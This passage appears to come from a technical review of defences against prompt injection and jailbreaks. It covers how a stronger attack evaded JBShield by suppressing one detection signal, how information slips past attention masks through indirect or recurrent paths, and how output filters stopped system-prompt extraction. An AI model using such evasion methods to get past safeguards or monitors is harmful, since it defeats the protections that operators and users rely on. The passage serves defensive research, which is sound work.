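Yang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in their checkpoint-based audit. The highest attack success rates across three models were 100% against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. Real attackers wouldn't have these checkpoints, but some of the resulting suffixes also worked on a separately released model with a newer version of SecAlign, so the weaknesses weren't just a product of the auditors' access.

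Even a test against an attack adapted to the defence can be too weak. JBShield, a jailbreak defence, reads two signals from a model's internal states, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both are strong enough. Its developers reported that a GCG attack modified to target it never succeeded on Llama-3-8B. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) presents a stronger attack that succeeded in 46.2% of attempts on average across five configurations, and in 53.4% in the most successful one. Against the full version of JBShield, which also alters the model's internal states, the attack succeeded in up to 30.7% of attempts.

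JBShield flags a prompt only when both its harmful-content signal and its jailbreak signal are active. The attack evaded it by keeping the harmful-content signal below its threshold, while the jailbreak signal stayed active. BASIS, the attention detector with two probes, has the same weakness.

Derya and Sunar also built a replacement, which measures how closely the model's internal states align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions. This gives 15 numbers for each prompt, and the detector flags prompts whose combination of numbers is unusual for either ordinary harmless or ordinary harmful prompts. It had an AUROC of 0.99 against the attack that broke JBShield. When the attacker knew everything about the new defence, the best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much compute.

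The attacker has conflicting goals, because weakening the refusal signal helps the jailbreak but also makes the 15 numbers look unusual. However, the people who built the defence also ran the attack, and JBShield's 0% came from its own developers too. Earlier attacks defeated detectors that looked for unusual internal states, although those detectors used the raw states instead of the refusal direction. The 7% is provisional because a better attack might succeed more often.

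### Harmless work

Refusing to read any tool output would stop most indirect prompt injections, but it would also make an agent useless. A test of usefulness should therefore include tasks that depend on outside text, especially tasks where the agent needs to follow legitimate instructions in that text. The AgentDyn benchmark, on which the learned gates did badly, has such tasks. Gupta and Tembey cite its finding that defences which look effective on fixed benchmarks can block helpful instructions.

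A false-alarm rate that seems acceptable for single prompts could also interrupt many long, harmless jobs. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool outputs, and an agent needs 50 of them to finish a job. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

Long conversations can also weaken the protection itself, so a defence that works on one email might fail after the agent has read ten. In the earlier worked example, added text with weight 24 cuts the request's share of a head's attention to 19%. If the added text comes from a tool, a gate of 0.1 reduces its weight to 2.4 and raises the request's share to 58%. But if the tool output grows to ten times its original length, its gated weight returns to 24 and the request's share falls back to 19%.

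If a defence boosts attention only to the user's first message, the agent may neglect a correction that the user makes later. Tests should therefore include conversations in which the user changes the task, both with and without an attack.

### Hard masks and learned gates

A hard mask, like the one that hides later tokens, sets an attention weight to exactly zero. A learned gate or bias only reduces the weight, so a token with a high enough score can still get a large weight.

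In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) add a learned bias to the model's attention scores. The application labels each token as coming from the developer, the assistant, the user or an outside source, and the model learns a bias for each pair of labels. The paper reports near-zero attack success on four datasets and resistance to white-box attacks. But the bias is finite, so these experimental results are not a guarantee.

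Blocking a single direct path isn't enough, even with a hard mask, because information can take an indirect one. Suppose an email comes before a line break, which comes before the last token of the prompt. If the mask blocks only attention from the last token to the email, attention can still copy some of the email's content to the line break in one layer, and from there to the last token in the next. The bias that Zhang, Huang and Gu use strongly suppresses attention only from the assistant's tokens to outside text, so information might also travel through a later user message.

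Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, closes these indirect paths by stopping every token outside a marked passage from reading any token inside it, in every head and layer. The proof that this works proceeds one layer at a time:

1. At the input, the vector of a token outside the passage doesn't depend on the passage's content.
2. If this is true of all the outside tokens at one layer, it is also true at the next, because they can read only one another and the MLP works on each token separately.
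3. It is therefore true at the last layer, so the passage's content can't affect the answer.

The guarantee applies to the content of a passage with a fixed length and position. The length can reveal information unless the software pads every passage to a standard length. The software must also give the same result every time, regardless of what else it is processing. It can't reuse keys and values stored while the passage was visible, and an attacker mustn't be able to forge the marker that ends the passage.

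Russinovich checked the mask on ten models with 0.5 to 120 billion parameters. Replacing the passage with other text of the same length left every internal value outside it exactly the same. In gpt-oss-120B, which normally uses only some of its specialised sub-networks for each token, this exact match required running all of them. When asked eight questions about facts that appeared only in the passage, models answered all of them without the mask and none with it.

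A model can still detect that text has been masked and guess what is missing. In a test with 18 code files, Russinovich masked the part of each file that contained a security flaw. The reviewing models reported the flaw in 28% to 44% of the files, depending on the model and the run, compared with false reports in 17% of harmless files. Some of the reports of masked flaws were guesses based on the surrounding code.

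Training a model to imitate the mask doesn't provide the same guarantee as the mask itself. In three models trained this way, changing the passage altered the output 14 to 23 times less than before training, but it still had some effect in all 40 documents tested.

The mask's main drawback is that the model can't use the hidden text at all. An assistant usually needs to use the facts in an email without obeying the instructions in it, and the proof doesn't cover that. A mask can hide the instructions and leave the facts visible only if something else has already told them apart, and a mistake at that stage would undermine the guarantee.

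### Models without attention weights

Some newer models replace many of their attention layers with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of reading each earlier token separately. In simple linear attention, this summary is a matrix S. For each new token with key k and value v, the layer updates it:

S ← S + v kᵀ

It then computes its output as Sq, where q is the current token's query. Each earlier token contributes its value times k·q, where k is that earlier token's key. The number k·q acts as an attention weight, but it can be negative and the weights needn't add up to 1, so the competition formula for softmax doesn't apply. DeltaNet also erases part of the summary as it adds new content, so a token's influence depends on the tokens that follow it. These designs have no ordinary table of attention weights for a detector to read or a gate to change.

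Qwen3.5-4B is a hybrid model, with three recurrent DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Russinovich trained a version of it to ignore marked passages, and attention to them fell from 2.75 to 0.29 times the attention given to a nearby passage of the same length. But the trained model still retrieved facts from the marked passages 46% of the time, because the information had travelled through the recurrent layers. A detector that monitored only attention would have missed this route.

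A stricter training method reduced retrieval to zero, so the leak wasn't inevitable. The exact mask can also work in hybrid models if the software computes the recurrent summary a second time without the passage, and the tokens outside the passage use that version. Any test of an attention defence on a hybrid model should also change the content of the untrusted text and check whether the output changes, since this can reveal information that arrives by any route.

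### Checks outside the model

An operator can also leave the model unprotected and check its output. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters turned off. They had another language model try to extract the secrets, adapting its approach over up to 500 rounds of ten attacks each.

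Five defences that relied on prompts or on screening the input all failed badly, after 39 to 277 rounds. An output filter, which blocked any response that contained part of the system prompt, leaked nothing. Deep and colleagues ran the filter three times alone and three times with the other defences, at 5,000 attacks per run. They report 15,000 attacks in total, but six such runs make 30,000, so 15,000 seems to be the number for each set-up.

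When all the other defences were tested together without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none revealed a secret. The filter therefore prevented the few remaining minor leaks, while the other defences together made serious leaks much less likely.

The filter's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the test and the filter detected leaks in nearly the same way, by searching for exact text. If the model had translated or encoded a secret, both could have missed it. Most of the authors also work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

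Moving a check outside the model doesn't make it reliable. Nasr and colleagues defeated three separate detection systems more than 90% of the time, and a fourth 71% of the time. The output filter applies a fixed rule that no prompt can change, but the rule protects only against what its author thought to specify. The filter works best when the operator can state exactly what must not happen, such as revealing a known password.

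Agents need similar rules for actions as well as text. A filter that searches for secrets won't stop an agent from following an injected instruction to delete a file, but the software could require the user's approval before any deletion. A fair comparison between such rules and an attention defence would test both on the same agent, let attackers adapt to each with the same budget, and count harmful actions and completed tasks. It should also test the two together, since an attention defence might prevent harmful actions that the rules don't cover.
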